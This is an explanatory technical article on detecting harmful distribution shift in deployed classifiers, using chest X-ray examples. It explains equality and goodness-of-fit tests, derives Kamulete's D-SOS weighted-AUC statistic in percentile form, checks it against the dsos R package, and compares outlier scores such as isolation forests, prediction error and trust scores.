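# Detecting adverse distribution shift in deployed classifiers with outlier-weighted goodness-of-fit tests

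## Distribution shift and why tests of equal distributions raise false alarms

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data used to build and check a statistical model and the data the model receives in use. It is a particular worry for classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes or give the probability that a case belongs to one. A classifier relies on patterns in the data it was built on. If those patterns do not hold in the new data, it may keep producing answers with no outward sign of trouble.

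Suppose a group of hospitals uses a classifier to estimate, from a chest X-ray, the probability that a patient has pneumonia. Its developers checked its accuracy on held-out labelled X-rays before deploying it. A software update later makes every image slightly brighter, but the classifier's outputs stay the same because it rescales brightness before doing anything else. This is a benign shift, a change in the data that doesn't make the classifier perform worse. Some of the hospitals then buy X-ray machines from another manufacturer. The new images have a different grain and contrast, and the classifier makes more mistakes on them. This is an adverse shift, a change in the data that makes the classifier perform worse by whatever measure the user has chosen. The hospitals want an alarm for the new machines but not for the brightness update.

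The autumn problem is realistic. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes an X-ray classifier that separated its classes less well on images from another manufacturer's equipment, patients of a different age or another hospital department. A change in the mix of patients can be enough to lower performance. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a classifier of retinal images caught between 50% and 79% of cases of serious diabetic eye disease, depending on the patients' ethnic group.

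Researchers usually sort shifts by what has changed, as *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) does. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, more elderly patients may arrive, but a given X-ray is as likely as before to mean pneumonia. In label shift (or prior shift), the proportions of the classes change but the inputs within each class look the same, as when pneumonia becomes more common in winter. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, for instance because doctors adopt a new definition of pneumonia.

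The type of shift does not determine whether it is adverse. A winter rise in pneumonia does little harm to a classifier that only ranks patients by risk, but it does harm one whose probabilities doctors treat as patients' actual risks. A pure concept shift can leave the distribution of X-rays unchanged, and then no comparison of X-rays will reveal it.

The direct remedy would be to keep measuring accuracy, but that requires labels, and a confirmed diagnosis may arrive weeks after the X-ray or never. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) write that operators commonly track changes in the data instead because labels are absent or late. They add that detecting a shift does not indicate how it affects the model.

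### How a two-sample test works

Operators track changes in the data by comparing a new sample with a reference sample, which they treat as the standard. Here the reference sample is the X-rays that the developers kept back, and the new sample is data from deployment, such as last month's X-rays. Suppose the hospitals compute the average brightness of each image and compare the means of the two samples. The means will differ a little even if nothing has changed, because the patients are different people. Operators use a two-sample test to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

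A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, under which no alarm is due. In an equality test, the null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. The operator reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, and works out how it would vary if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. It is not the probability that nothing has changed, and it does not measure the size of the change.

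The operator raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, often 0.05. That level is also the false-alarm rate. At 0.05, a daily test will raise about 18 alarms a year even if nothing ever changes. Power is the probability of an alarm when the shift the test is meant to catch has occurred. Lowering the level reduces both false alarms and power. More data raise power at the same level.

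A test can also be two-sided, counting departures in either direction, or one-sided, counting departures in only one. A two-sided test of brightness responds as readily to darker images as to brighter ones. If the difference in means is 1.8 times its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation), the two-sided p-value is about 0.07, and the one-sided p-value in the direction of the difference is half that. At a level of 0.05, only the one-sided test raises an alarm. The one-sided test appeals to someone monitoring a classifier because an improvement in the data doesn't require an alarm.

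Many two-sample tests give the same result if the samples are exchanged. A goodness-of-fit test instead checks whether a sample conforms to a standard. In textbooks, the standard is a theoretical curve, such as the normal distribution, but a reference sample can take its place. The two samples then have different roles and are no longer exchangeable. The hospital needs to know whether the new X-rays conform to the developers' X-rays, not the reverse.

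### From distribution functions to the AUC

Two samples can have equal means even when one has many more extreme cases, so comparing means can miss large differences between them. The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(t), describes a sample in full by giving the share of cases at or below every value t. The share above t is 1 − F(t). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a widely used test of equal distributions, uses the largest vertical gap between the two samples' CDFs as its statistic, regardless of which CDF is higher.

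The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is another way to draw the same two functions. As a threshold t moves from the highest value to the lowest, the curve plots the share of the reference sample above t on the horizontal axis and the share of the new sample above t on the vertical axis. The curve lies along the diagonal if the samples are alike and bulges above it if the new sample has higher values.

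The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a random new case has a higher value than a random reference case, with ties counting half. For example, if the reference values are 1, 3 and 5 and the new values are 2, 4 and 6, one third of the reference cases and two thirds of the new cases lie above a threshold of 3.5, which gives one point on the curve. The new case is higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 6/9, or about 0.67. Two samples from the same distribution would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

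(The same quantity is familiar as a mark of a classifier's quality, where the two groups are sick and healthy patients instead of new and reference cases.)

Unlike the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the AUC shows the direction of a difference, so an AUC of 0.67 becomes 0.33 when the samples are swapped. A one-sided test can therefore raise an alarm only when the AUC is well above 0.5. However, the ordinary AUC gives differences among typical cases as much weight as differences among the most extreme ones.

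### What a million cases do to an equality test

If the brightness update raises average brightness by 0.01 standard deviations across images, and each sample has n images, the standard error of the difference in means is √(2/n) standard deviations. The usual z statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, and a two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With a million images in each sample, z is about 0.01/0.0014, or 7, so the test raises an alarm.

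| Cases in each sample | Expected z | Two-sided p-value at that z | Chance of an alarm at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 2.24 | 0.025 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.07 | about 1.5 in a trillion | practically 100% |

The shift is the same in every row. If brightness follows a normal curve, the AUC is 0.503, which means that a random new image is brighter than a random reference image 50.3% of the time. The two CDFs never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points. The p-value in the last row is overwhelming evidence that the difference is not exactly zero, even though nothing that matters to a patient has changed.

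A statistician calls an alarm false if it goes off while the null hypothesis is true, whereas hospital staff call it false if the change it detects does no harm. The null hypothesis is false after the brightness update, so an equality test that goes off is working as designed, even though the hospital wastes a morning on a harmless change.

A stricter level does not help much, because even at a level of one in a million, the test with a million cases would raise an alarm more than 98% of the time. Discarding data does not help either. It would prevent alarms about the brightness update, but the test would also rarely detect the change caused by the new machines. Suppose that these machines supply one image in a hundred and raise an informative measurement by three standard deviations on those images. The overall mean then moves by 0.03 standard deviations, and with only 1,000 cases on each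 side, a test of means would detect the shift about one time in ten.

People who run machine learning systems have met this problem in practice. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a paper from Google, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued that errors in the input data can cancel out any gains from better algorithms. But they found statistical tests for changes in distribution "too sensitive and also uninformative for the typical scale of data" in these systems, and looked for other ways to quantify change. Kamulete quotes this complaint in *A 10-minute Crash Course* as a reason practitioners distrust the tests. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work in which comparing current data with a rolling sample of past data led to too many false alerts.

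### *Failing Loudly* and the work that followed

The best-known trial of equality tests for detecting distribution shift is *Failing Loudly*, a 2019 NeurIPS paper by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton. They wanted systems to give a warning when their inputs change, and they tested the null hypothesis that the two input distributions were equal.

An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one number at a time, so they first reduced each image to a shorter list of numbers. They compared several ways to do this, including principal components, random projections, compression by a neural network and the class probabilities from an ordinary classifier. They then ran either a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number, with a stricter significance level to allow for the many tests, or a single test on the whole list. The single test used the maximum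 mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the samples' averages over a large family of functions.

The data were handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The researchers altered the new sample by adding noise, rotating images, making changes designed to fool a classifier or removing part of one class, and varied its size from 10 to 10,000 images. Separate tests on the classifier's outputs did best overall. They detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 50 and 79% from 10,000, compared with 3%, 26% and 72% for the same tests on raw pixels. Operators already have the classifier, so they can use it as a shift detector with little extra work.

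Two smaller results bear more directly on false alarms. COIL-100 is a collection of photographs of objects taken from all around. When Rabanser and colleagues took the reference sample from one half of the circle and the new sample from the other, the tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a shift between the two published parts of MNIST, which were supposed to be a random split. The sixes in one part lean slightly to the right, and a test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers checked this shift and found it harmless too.

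That check needed labels. They trained a second classifier to tell new images from reference images, obtained true labels for the images it most confidently marked as new, and measured the original classifier's accuracy on those. In their experiments, labeling between a thousandth and a hundredth of the sample was enough. They conceded that having someone available to supply correct labels is a strong assumption.

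In later work, *Ensembling Shift Detectors* kept the null hypothesis of equal distributions, combined several detectors and adapted their significance levels to the data. Other methods try to detect harmful shifts specifically. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) lists several, including one by Amoukou and colleagues from 2024 that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors and monitors those estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as an excessive rise in the model's expected loss over its level on the original data.

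Recent experiments show that equality tests also raise needless alarms on small samples. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of monitor on pretrained classifiers for tabular data, using batches of 128 cases. They counted a shift as benign if it reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than about 4.8 percentage points. The MMD test raised an alarm every time on five of the seven benign shifts, including one that increased accuracy by 9.4 points. Averaged over the table of results, it raised an alarm in 94% of trials with a harmful shift and 83% of trials with a benign one, so an operator could learn very little from an alarm. The researchers' own monitor did better overall but still raised an alarm almost every time on two of the benign shifts, and they argue that no monitor that uses only the inputs' features can track harm perfectly.

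With only 128 cases, sample size cannot explain these false alarms. The benign shifts are large, but in directions that hardly affect the classifier's accuracy. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, isolated this effect in two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier turns an image into a list of 1,024 numbers, and its last layer computes the outputs from that list. Because there are far fewer outputs than numbers, the list can change in some ways without changing any output. The researchers made six such changes. An MMD test on a summary of the list raised an alarm all six times, while the same test on the five outputs of interest never did.

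Both classifiers had fallen short of the researchers' own quality threshold, which might cast doubt on the result, but two better networks showed the same split. When the researchers deliberately distorted the outputs of those two networks, the test on the internal list raised no alarm in any of the six cases, although the larger distortions made the predictions worse. An equality test can therefore raise false alarms or miss harmful changes, depending on which numbers the operator compares.

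Alarms about harmless changes can be useful. Badea and colleagues note that such an alarm may justify checking how the images were made and processed, even while predictions are stable. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which used X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19, found that monitoring a model's performance is a poor way to detect changes in its inputs. An equality test is the right tool for a hospital that wants to know whether anything at all has changed. It becomes a problem when its alarm leads the hospital to withdraw or retrain the model, which Kamulete calls costly and ineffective when the shift is benign.

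For those decisions, the hospital instead needs to know whether the new data are worse than the reference data where the classifier is vulnerable. A test of this needs a standard for "worse", counts only changes in that direction, and gives some cases more weight than others. Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, built such a test, called D-SOS ("dataset shift with outlier scores"). Its null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample, and how much worsening to tolerate is a separate decision. If "worse" refers to the classifier's errors and not to brightness, the spring update satisfies this null hypothesis whether the sample has a thousand images or a million.

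## The weighted test statistic: counting outliers at every threshold

To test whether new data are worse than reference data, an operator needs a single number that grows as bad cases become more common in the new sample. D-SOS computes this number by scoring every case and comparing the share of each sample that scores above a threshold. It repeats the comparison at every threshold and adds up the results, with more weight on the high thresholds.

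Each case gets one outlier score, however many measurements it contains, and a higher score means a worse case. The user decides what "worse" means. For example, the score could rise as an X-ray looks less like the reference X-rays, or as the classifier becomes less sure of its answer. The contamination rate at a threshold s is the share of cases in a sample that score above s. C_ref(s) and C_new(s) are the contamination rates of the reference and new samples.

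Suppose the hospitals score 1,000 reference X-rays and 1,000 new ones and count the cases above three thresholds:

| Reference X-rays above the threshold | New X-rays above the threshold | Difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 505 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 140 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.2 |

At the middle threshold, the new sample has 40% more cases than the reference sample, but an operator who checked only the first or last threshold would have missed this. Choosing the threshold after seeing the counts would not be a fair test, because with many thresholds, chance alone will produce a sizeable gap at one of them. It is safer to use all the thresholds and decide beforehand how much weight each one gets.

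### Zhang's general form

The idea of adding up comparisons over all thresholds comes from the statistician Jin Zhang. Zhang (2002), in *Powerful goodness-of-fit tests based on the likelihood ratio*, constructed a general test that yields several older tests as special cases. Its statistic is

Z = ∫ z(s) w(s) ds

Here z(s) measures the evidence that the two contamination rates differ at threshold s. The weight function w(s) sets how much that evidence counts, and the integral adds up the weighted evidence over all thresholds.

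The contamination rate at threshold s is one minus the CDF at s, so two distributions are equal exactly when their contamination rates agree at every threshold. Testing whether two distributions are equal is therefore equivalent to testing whether their contamination rates are equal at each threshold. Each of these tests is much simpler because it only compares two proportions.

Two classical tests show how the general form works. The Cramér–von Mises test takes the squared gap between the two CDFs at each threshold and averages it over the reference distribution:

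n ∫ [F_new(s) − F_ref(s)]² f_ref(s) ds

In this formula n is the number of new cases, and f_ref is the density of the reference scores, meaning the share of reference cases per unit of score. Multiplying by f_ref makes each hundredth of the reference distribution count equally, whether its scores lie close together or far apart. So z(s) is n times the squared gap, and w(s) is f_ref(s). The Anderson–Darling test has the same z(s) but a different weight:

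w(s) = f_ref(s) / {F_ref(s) [1 − F_ref(s)]}

As *Comparison of different goodness-of-fit tests* notes, this weight strongly emphasizes deviations at both ends of the distribution. It does so because a contamination rate varies less by chance near the ends than in the middle. With 1,000 new cases and a reference distribution that the operator knows exactly, the share of new cases above the median has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. At the 99th percentile, the standard error is 0.3 points, and the same gap is more than three standard errors.

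Dividing by F_ref(1 − F_ref) corrects for this. It multiplies the squared gap by 4 at the median, by 11 at the 10th and 90th percentiles, and by 101 at the 1st and 99th. The formula is symmetric, so the lowest values receive as much extra weight as the highest.

Zhang also created new tests by replacing the squared gap with a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares how probable the observed count above a threshold is under the new sample's own rate with how probable it is under the reference rate. In *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026), it has this form (leaving out the "(s)" after each F):

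G²(s) = 2n {F_new log(F_new / F_ref) + (1 − F_new) log[(1 − F_new) / (1 − F_ref)]}

One of Zhang's tests takes the largest value of G² over all thresholds, and the other two add up its values with different weights. *A comprehensive empirical power comparison of univariate goodness-of-fit tests* (2020) reports that Zhang intended the three tests as more powerful counterparts of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Anderson–Darling and Cramér–von Mises tests. Simulations have largely confirmed their power, and *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* reports that they have "top tier power".

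All these tests are two-sided, though, which is a drawback for monitoring a classifier. Squared gaps and G² are positive whichever sample has more high scores.

### The three changes in D-SOS

Kamulete kept Zhang's thresholds and weights but changed what the test compares, where the weight falls and how the test measures a difference. Kamulete (2023) explains all three changes in *System and method for detecting data drift*, US patent 11,544,634 B2. The Royal Bank of Canada applied for the patent in June 2020, about a year before the first version of the D-SOS paper appeared, and received it on 3 January 2023.

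The first change is the score function. Zhang's test compares the measurements themselves, where both very low and very high values can be a problem. An X-ray, for instance, may be unusable because it is too dark or too bright. A suitable score function gives both kinds of image a high outlier score, so all the problem cases fall in the upper tail. It also lets the test handle many measurements per case, whereas Zhang's test handles only one.

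The second change follows from the first. If only high scores are bad, extra weight on the lower tail is wasted, so Kamulete uses the weight

w(s) = [C_ref(s) − 1]²

The patent gives the weight as 1 − C_ref(s)[2 − C_ref(s)], which equals (1 − C_ref(s))². At the lowest threshold, every reference case counts as an outlier, so C_ref is 1 and the weight is 0. The weight is 0.25 at the median, 0.81 at the threshold that 10% of reference cases exceed, and 1 at the highest threshold.

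Kamulete writes in *System and method for detecting data drift* that D-SOS "chases the tails", but this weight favors the highest thresholds only moderately. If the thresholds are evenly spaced by reference percentile, the top tenth carry 27% of the total weight and the top hundredth only 3%. The weight mainly discounts the lower half, which carries 12.5%. Kamulete notes that other formulas could serve the same purpose.

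A harsher approach is to discard every score below some cut-off. Kamulete illustrates this too, applying a rank test to only the top tenth of scores, which gave a p-value of 0.859. Such a test compares only how high the remaining scores are, so it cannot detect that the new sample has more of them.

The third change is the statistic. D-SOS uses the weighted AUC (WAUC), which Kamulete calls T:

T = ∫ C_new(s) f_ref(s) w(s) ds

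Without the weight, this integral is the ordinary AUC. Like the AUC, T depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm leaves T unchanged. Kamulete chose a rank-based statistic because a score function is usually an approximation, and its ordering of cases is more reliable than its exact values.

The formula for T contains no subtraction, so the operator compares T with the value it would have if the new sample's contamination rates equalled the reference sample's. The difference between those two values is the weighted sum of all the gaps C_new(s) − C_ref(s). The gaps keep their signs because T doesn't square them.

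Both the density and the weight come from the reference sample, which makes D-SOS a goodness-of-fit test.

### The same statistic in percentiles

T is much easier to interpret in terms of reference percentiles. The reference percentile u of a score is the fraction of reference scores at or below it. The derivation below starts from Kamulete's formula and assumes a large reference sample without ties.

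Since C_ref(s) = 1 − u, the weight [C_ref(s) − 1]² is simply u². When the threshold rises by a small amount ds, u rises by f_ref(s) ds. So the integral over scores turns into an integral over percentiles:

T = ∫₀¹ C_new(u) u² du

Here C_new(u) is the share of new cases with a reference percentile above u. Let g(u) be the density of the new cases' percentiles, which is the rate at which C_new(u) falls as u rises. Integration by parts gives

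T = [C_new(u) u³/3]₀¹ + ∫₀¹ (u³/3) g(u) du

The bracket is zero at both ends, because no new case lies above u = 1 and because u³ is zero at u = 0. What remains is one third of the average of u³ over the new cases:

T = ⅓ × mean of u³

A new case at percentile v lies above every threshold from 0 to v, and adding up the weight u² over those thresholds gives v³/3.

If the samples are alike, the new cases' percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean of u³ is then 1/4, so T is 1/12, or about 0.083. T can range from 0 to 1/3, and it reaches 1/3 when every new case scores higher than every reference case.

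The ordinary AUC has an even simpler percentile form, the mean of u. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* makes the equivalent point for classifiers, that the AUC equals the average true-negative rate. Here, the true-negative rate is the share of reference cases below a threshold. If each new case's score serves in turn as the threshold, that share is the case's reference percentile.

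Like the AUC, T can also be read as a probability. A case at percentile u outscores three independently drawn reference cases with probability u³, so 3T is the probability that a random new case outscores all three. If the samples are alike, each of the four cases is equally likely to have the highest score, so 3T is 1/4, which gives T = 1/12 without calculus.

### A worked example

Suppose four new X-rays have reference percentiles of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, where 1.0 means the X-ray scores at least as high as every reference X-ray. The AUC is the mean of these percentiles, 0.65, compared with 0.5 for samples that are alike. The cubes of the percentiles are 0.008, 0.125, 0.729 and 1, and their mean is 0.4655. T is a third of that mean, 0.155, compared with 0.083 for samples that are alike.

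Adding up over thresholds gives the same totals and shows where each excess comes from:

| Reference percentile of the threshold | New cases above the threshold | Weight | Contribution to the AUC's excess | Contribution to T's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 100% | 0 to 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 75% | 0.04 to 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.0055 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.25 to 0.81 | 0.080 | 0.0477 |
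| 0.9 to 1 | 25% | 0.81 to 1 | 0.020 | 0.0182 |
| All thresholds | | | 0.150 | 0.0718 |

Thresholds below the median account for a third of the AUC's excess but only 8% of T's, while the top tenth of thresholds account for 13% of the AUC's excess and 25% of T's. Moving one X-ray from 0.4 to 0.5 on the scale raises the AUC by as much as moving it from 0.9 to 1.0, but the second move raises T more than four times as much as the first.

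Four cases are too few to support a conclusion. T's larger proportional rise alone doesn't make it stronger evidence, because the two statistics vary by different amounts by chance. Computing a p-value from T is a separate step.

If the four X-rays are instead better than usual by the same amounts, with percentiles of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the AUC drops to 0.35 and T to 0.053. The null hypothesis in D-SOS is that T is no higher than it would be for interchangeable samples, and only a value well above that level counts against it. A sample with fewer outliers lowers T, so it triggers no alarm, however large the improvement. The Cramér–von Mises statistic is 0.133 for both sets of four because it weights departures in either direction equally.

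### Checking the formula against the software

The derivation agrees with Kamulete's R package, dsos. The file *R/wauc-statistic.R* computes the contamination rates of the reference scores, subtracts 1 from each, squares the results, and then adds up the weighted area under the ROC curve in narrow strips. If all cases have the same score, the function skips the calculation and returns 1/12. Because this value is hard-coded, it confirms the value for "no difference" but does not check the algebra.

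The code's sum over the strips closely matches the percentile form. With 1,000 reference scores and no ties, the code gives 0.1554 for the four X-rays, and the percentile form gives 0.1552. For samples that are alike, the code averages 0.0836 instead of 0.0833. The code's values are slightly high because it gives each strip the weight at its upper edge. This excess shrinks as the reference sample grows, and the average for samples that are alike falls from 0.0859 with 100 reference cases to 0.0836 with 1,000.

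Ties have a larger effect. Suppose a score takes only two values and each sample is split evenly between them. The samples are alike, yet the code's sum is 0.219, far above 1/12. An operator with a coarse score should therefore use a permutation test, which compares T with the values the same scores would produce if the samples were interchangeable, rather than judge T by its distance from 1/12.

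### Earlier versions of the idea

Much of D-SOS already existed in separate pieces before 2020. Kamulete traces the weighted AUC to a 1989 paper by Wieand and colleagues on comparing diagnostic markers. *Weighted area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Li and Fine, 2010) developed it for gene selection, the search for genes whose activity distinguishes two groups, such as patients with and without a disease. Researchers in that field had been using the partial AUC, which measures the area under only part of the ROC curve. Li and Fine objected that the partial AUC cannot weight thresholds differently and that it leaves many genes tied.

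The partial AUC is a crude weighted AUC, with a weight of 1 inside the chosen stretch and 0 outside it. Even this crude weighting can change whether a difference is significant. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes how Jiang and colleagues compared a computer system with radiologists at telling malignant from benign growths on mammograms. Over the whole ROC curve, the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.21). Jiang and colleagues then considered only the thresholds that catch more than 90% of cancers, because missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. Over those thresholds, the computer was significantly better (p = 0.03).

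So Li and Fine already had the statistic and the argument for unequal weights. But they used the statistic to rank genes by comparing each gene's activity in two groups of patients, not to check a new sample against a standard.

In 1993, Regina Liu and Kesar Singh proposed a quality index similar to the other half of D-SOS. It uses data depth, a measure of how central a point is in a cloud of points, with deeper points nearer the middle. The index is the probability that a random reference case is no deeper than a random new case, with both depths measured relative to the reference sample. It is 0.5 when the samples are alike and falls below 0.5 when the new cases lie further out.

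If the outlier score is depth with its sign reversed, the AUC is one minus Liu and Singh's index, ignoring ties. Zuo and He (2006), in *On the limiting distributions of multivariate depth-based rank sum statistics*, describe the test based on this index as an extension of the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to data with several measurements per case. The Wilcoxon test is a standard test that uses the same pairwise comparisons as the AUC. Researchers had applied the extended test in quality control to check whether new output was worse than output from a process in good order, a question much like the hospitals'. Those applications relied on a large-sample distribution that Liu and Singh had only conjectured, and Zuo and He proved the conjecture under general conditions.

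Liu and Singh used depth to score how outlying each case is relative to a reference sample, then compared the ranks. Their index weights all thresholds equally. D-SOS keeps their comparison but weights thresholds unequally and lets the user supply the score, which can reflect the classifier's likely errors.

### Information the statistic discards

In D-SOS, Zhang's equivalence between equal distributions and equal contamination rates holds only for the scores. Two samples can have identical score distributions even though their data differ. Suppose the score is the distance between an image's brightness and the average brightness of the reference images, and half of the reference images are darker than average. If the new images are all brighter than that average but have the same distribution of distances, every contamination rate stays the same and T does not detect the shift.

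Kamulete accepts this limitation in *System and method for detecting data drift*, writing that the test's power depends on how well the scores preserve the information needed to tell outliers from ordinary cases. Losing information is sometimes useful, as when Badea and colleagues altered the internal numbers of X-ray classifiers without altering the outputs. A score computed from the outputs would have stayed the same, and an operator who cares only about the outputs would want no alarm. But if the score omits something that affects the classifier's accuracy, no choice of weights can recover it.

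T also discards information about the scores themselves. Gaps at different thresholds can cancel in T because, unlike the Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling tests, it does not square them. Suppose a quarter of the new X-rays score higher than every reference X-ray, and the other three quarters score lower than every reference X-ray. The mean of u³ is 1/4, so T is 1/12, the same as if nothing had changed. Few hospitals would accept a quarter of their images being worse than any reference image because the rest had improved.

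Such a split is extreme, but milder versions are plausible. For instance, a hospital might replace most of its machines with better ones, but one of the new machines might be faulty. T measures whether the new sample is worse on balance, so it cannot rule out that the worst cases have become more common.

Ranks also discard how far a score exceeds the reference sample. A new case that barely exceeds the highest reference score has a percentile of 1, and so does one that exceeds it a hundredfold. If a new machine supplies one X-ray in a hundred, and every one of them outscores the whole reference sample, T rises only from 0.0833 to 0.0858, no matter how bad those images are. This limits the effect of a few extreme scores, but a small group of terrible images can go undetected in a large sample. Partly for this reason, an operator should also look at individual cases. Kamulete's patent provides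 for this by reporting the most anomalous cases whatever the p-value.

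## Choosing an outlier score: how users state what counts as worse

D-SOS can detect only the kinds of worsening that its outlier scores reflect. For example, an operator can test for odd-looking X-rays or for likely misdiagnoses, depending on which get high scores. *Bring Your Own Scores*, a tutorial for Kamulete's R package dsos, shows how to plug in any score. Its example compares two species of iris but gives every flower a random number as its score. The species look very different, but because the scores are random, the test can raise alarms only at its false-alarm rate.

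Kamulete's own experiments use four scores. *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores* (Kamulete, 2022), the manual for the R package, explains how the software computes each one. Three come from a random forest. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions about their measurements, and a random forest averages the outputs of many such trees, each built from a random part of the data. Kamulete's forests have 500 trees, each trained on two thirds of the cases, so for each case about 167 trees were trained without it. An out-of-bag score uses only those trees, which makes it fairer than a score from trees trained on that case's label.

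### The probability of belonging to the new sample

To compute this score, the operator pools the two samples, labels each case as reference or new, and trains a random forest to predict the label. A case's score is the out-of-bag probability that it belongs to the new sample. The hospitals would not need diagnoses, because the only labels are "reference" and "new".

If the two samples come from the same distribution, the forest can do no better than chance at telling them apart. If they differ, it can detect almost any change in the inputs, given enough data, including the harmless brightness update if it receives the raw images. It cannot detect a new definition of pneumonia that leaves the X-rays unchanged.

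A high score means that a case is typical of the new sample, whether or not the classifier does worse on it. Suppose the new machines produce sharper images and the classifier makes fewer mistakes on them. The forest will give these images high scores, and D-SOS will raise an alarm even though performance has improved. With this score, D-SOS is effectively an equality test, and Kamulete uses it as a stand-in for such tests.

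### The isolation score

An isolation forest finds outliers by cutting the data at random. Each tree picks a measurement, picks a cut point between its lowest and highest values, and repeats this on both sides until every case stands alone. An unusual case usually ends up alone after only a few cuts. If h is the average number of cuts a case needs, and c is the number expected for an average case in a tree of that size, the score is

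2^(−h/c)

In trees built from 256 cases, c is about 10.2. A case that needs 10 cuts scores about 0.5, and one that needs 5 cuts scores 0.71. In the August 2022 version of the software, Kamulete raises every score below 0.6 to 0.6, so all the typical cases tie and the differences among them are ignored.

The score needs no labels in either sample. It is roughly the reverse of density, which is how closely the reference cases cluster around a point. It suits the hospitals' new machines if the grain and contrast of their images are rare among the reference X-rays. But rarity is a poor guide to harm. An unusual exposure may make no difference to the classifier, and a shift towards common but difficult cases will lower the scores while the classifier gets worse.

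An isolation forest also does not account for which measurements matter to the classifier. If each cut uses one of 1,000 measurements chosen at random, a path of ten cuts has only about a 1% chance of using a given measurement, so a large change in the one measurement that a diagnosis depends on may barely change the score.

### The prediction error

The error score is one minus the probability the model gave the true class. If the model gives an X-ray a 0.8 probability of pneumonia, the error score is 0.2 if the patient has pneumonia and 0.8 if not.

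The operator needs true labels for both samples to use this score, according to *rd_pt*, a page of the dsos documentation. However, it is the only one of the four scores that can detect a pure concept shift. If doctors adopt a new definition of pneumonia, the X-rays and the classifier's outputs stay the same, but the errors change. The brightness update doesn't change any of the error scores.

Late labels can bias the result. If the hospitals confirm severe cases sooner than mild ones, the X-rays that already have a diagnosis are not a representative sample of last month's patients. An operator who has labels for both samples could also compare the error rates directly.

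Kamulete's function could mislead users because it measures the errors of a new random forest trained on the reference sample, not those of the deployed classifier. A shift may harm either model without harming the other, so the hospitals should compute the score from their own classifier's outputs. A later version of Kamulete's manual, *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores* 0.1.2, lists no ready-made scores, so users must supply their own.

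### The uncertainty of the prediction

The uncertainty score estimates how much a prediction would vary if the developers had happened to collect different reference cases. A forest offers a rough answer because each of its trees uses a different part of the data. Kamulete takes the class that the forest rates most probable, collects the probability that each tree gives to that class, and computes the standard error of their mean:

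score = (standard deviation of the trees' probabilities) / √(number of trees)

With 167 trees, a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a score of 0.004, and a standard deviation of 0.30 gives 0.023. If a new case used all 500 trees, its score would be about 1.7 times smaller than that of a reference case with the same standard deviation. Kamulete's code avoids this by scoring each new case on a random subset of the trees, with about as many trees as a reference case has.

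The documentation in *Dataset Shift via Resampling (Prediction) Uncertainty* states that both samples need labels, but the code uses labels only to train the forest on the reference sample. The hospitals could therefore compute this score before any new diagnosis arrives.

The score tends to be high near the border between two classes and in regions with few reference cases. It misses concept shifts and errors on which the trees agree. It can also miss ambiguous cases. If half of the patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia, and every tree gives such images a probability of 0.5, the standard error is zero even though the prediction is no better than chance.

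### Trust scores and expected costs

Kamulete suggests extending D-SOS to other scores, such as the trust score that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018. The trust score compares a classifier's prediction with the nearest labelled reference cases, after the user has discarded the outliers in each class. It is the distance from the case being classified to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class.

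Suppose an X-ray lies at a distance of 2 from the nearest typical pneumonia image and 6 from the nearest typical healthy one. If the classifier predicts pneumonia, the trust score is 6/2, or 3. If it predicts a healthy patient, the trust score is 2/6, or 0.33. A higher trust score is better, so the operator has to reverse it before using it in D-SOS. Computing the score requires labels only for the reference sample.

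The trust score is a ratio, so it is the same for distances of 20 and 60 as for 2 and 6. An X-ray unlike anything in the reference sample can therefore have a high trust score if it is much nearer to one class than to the other.

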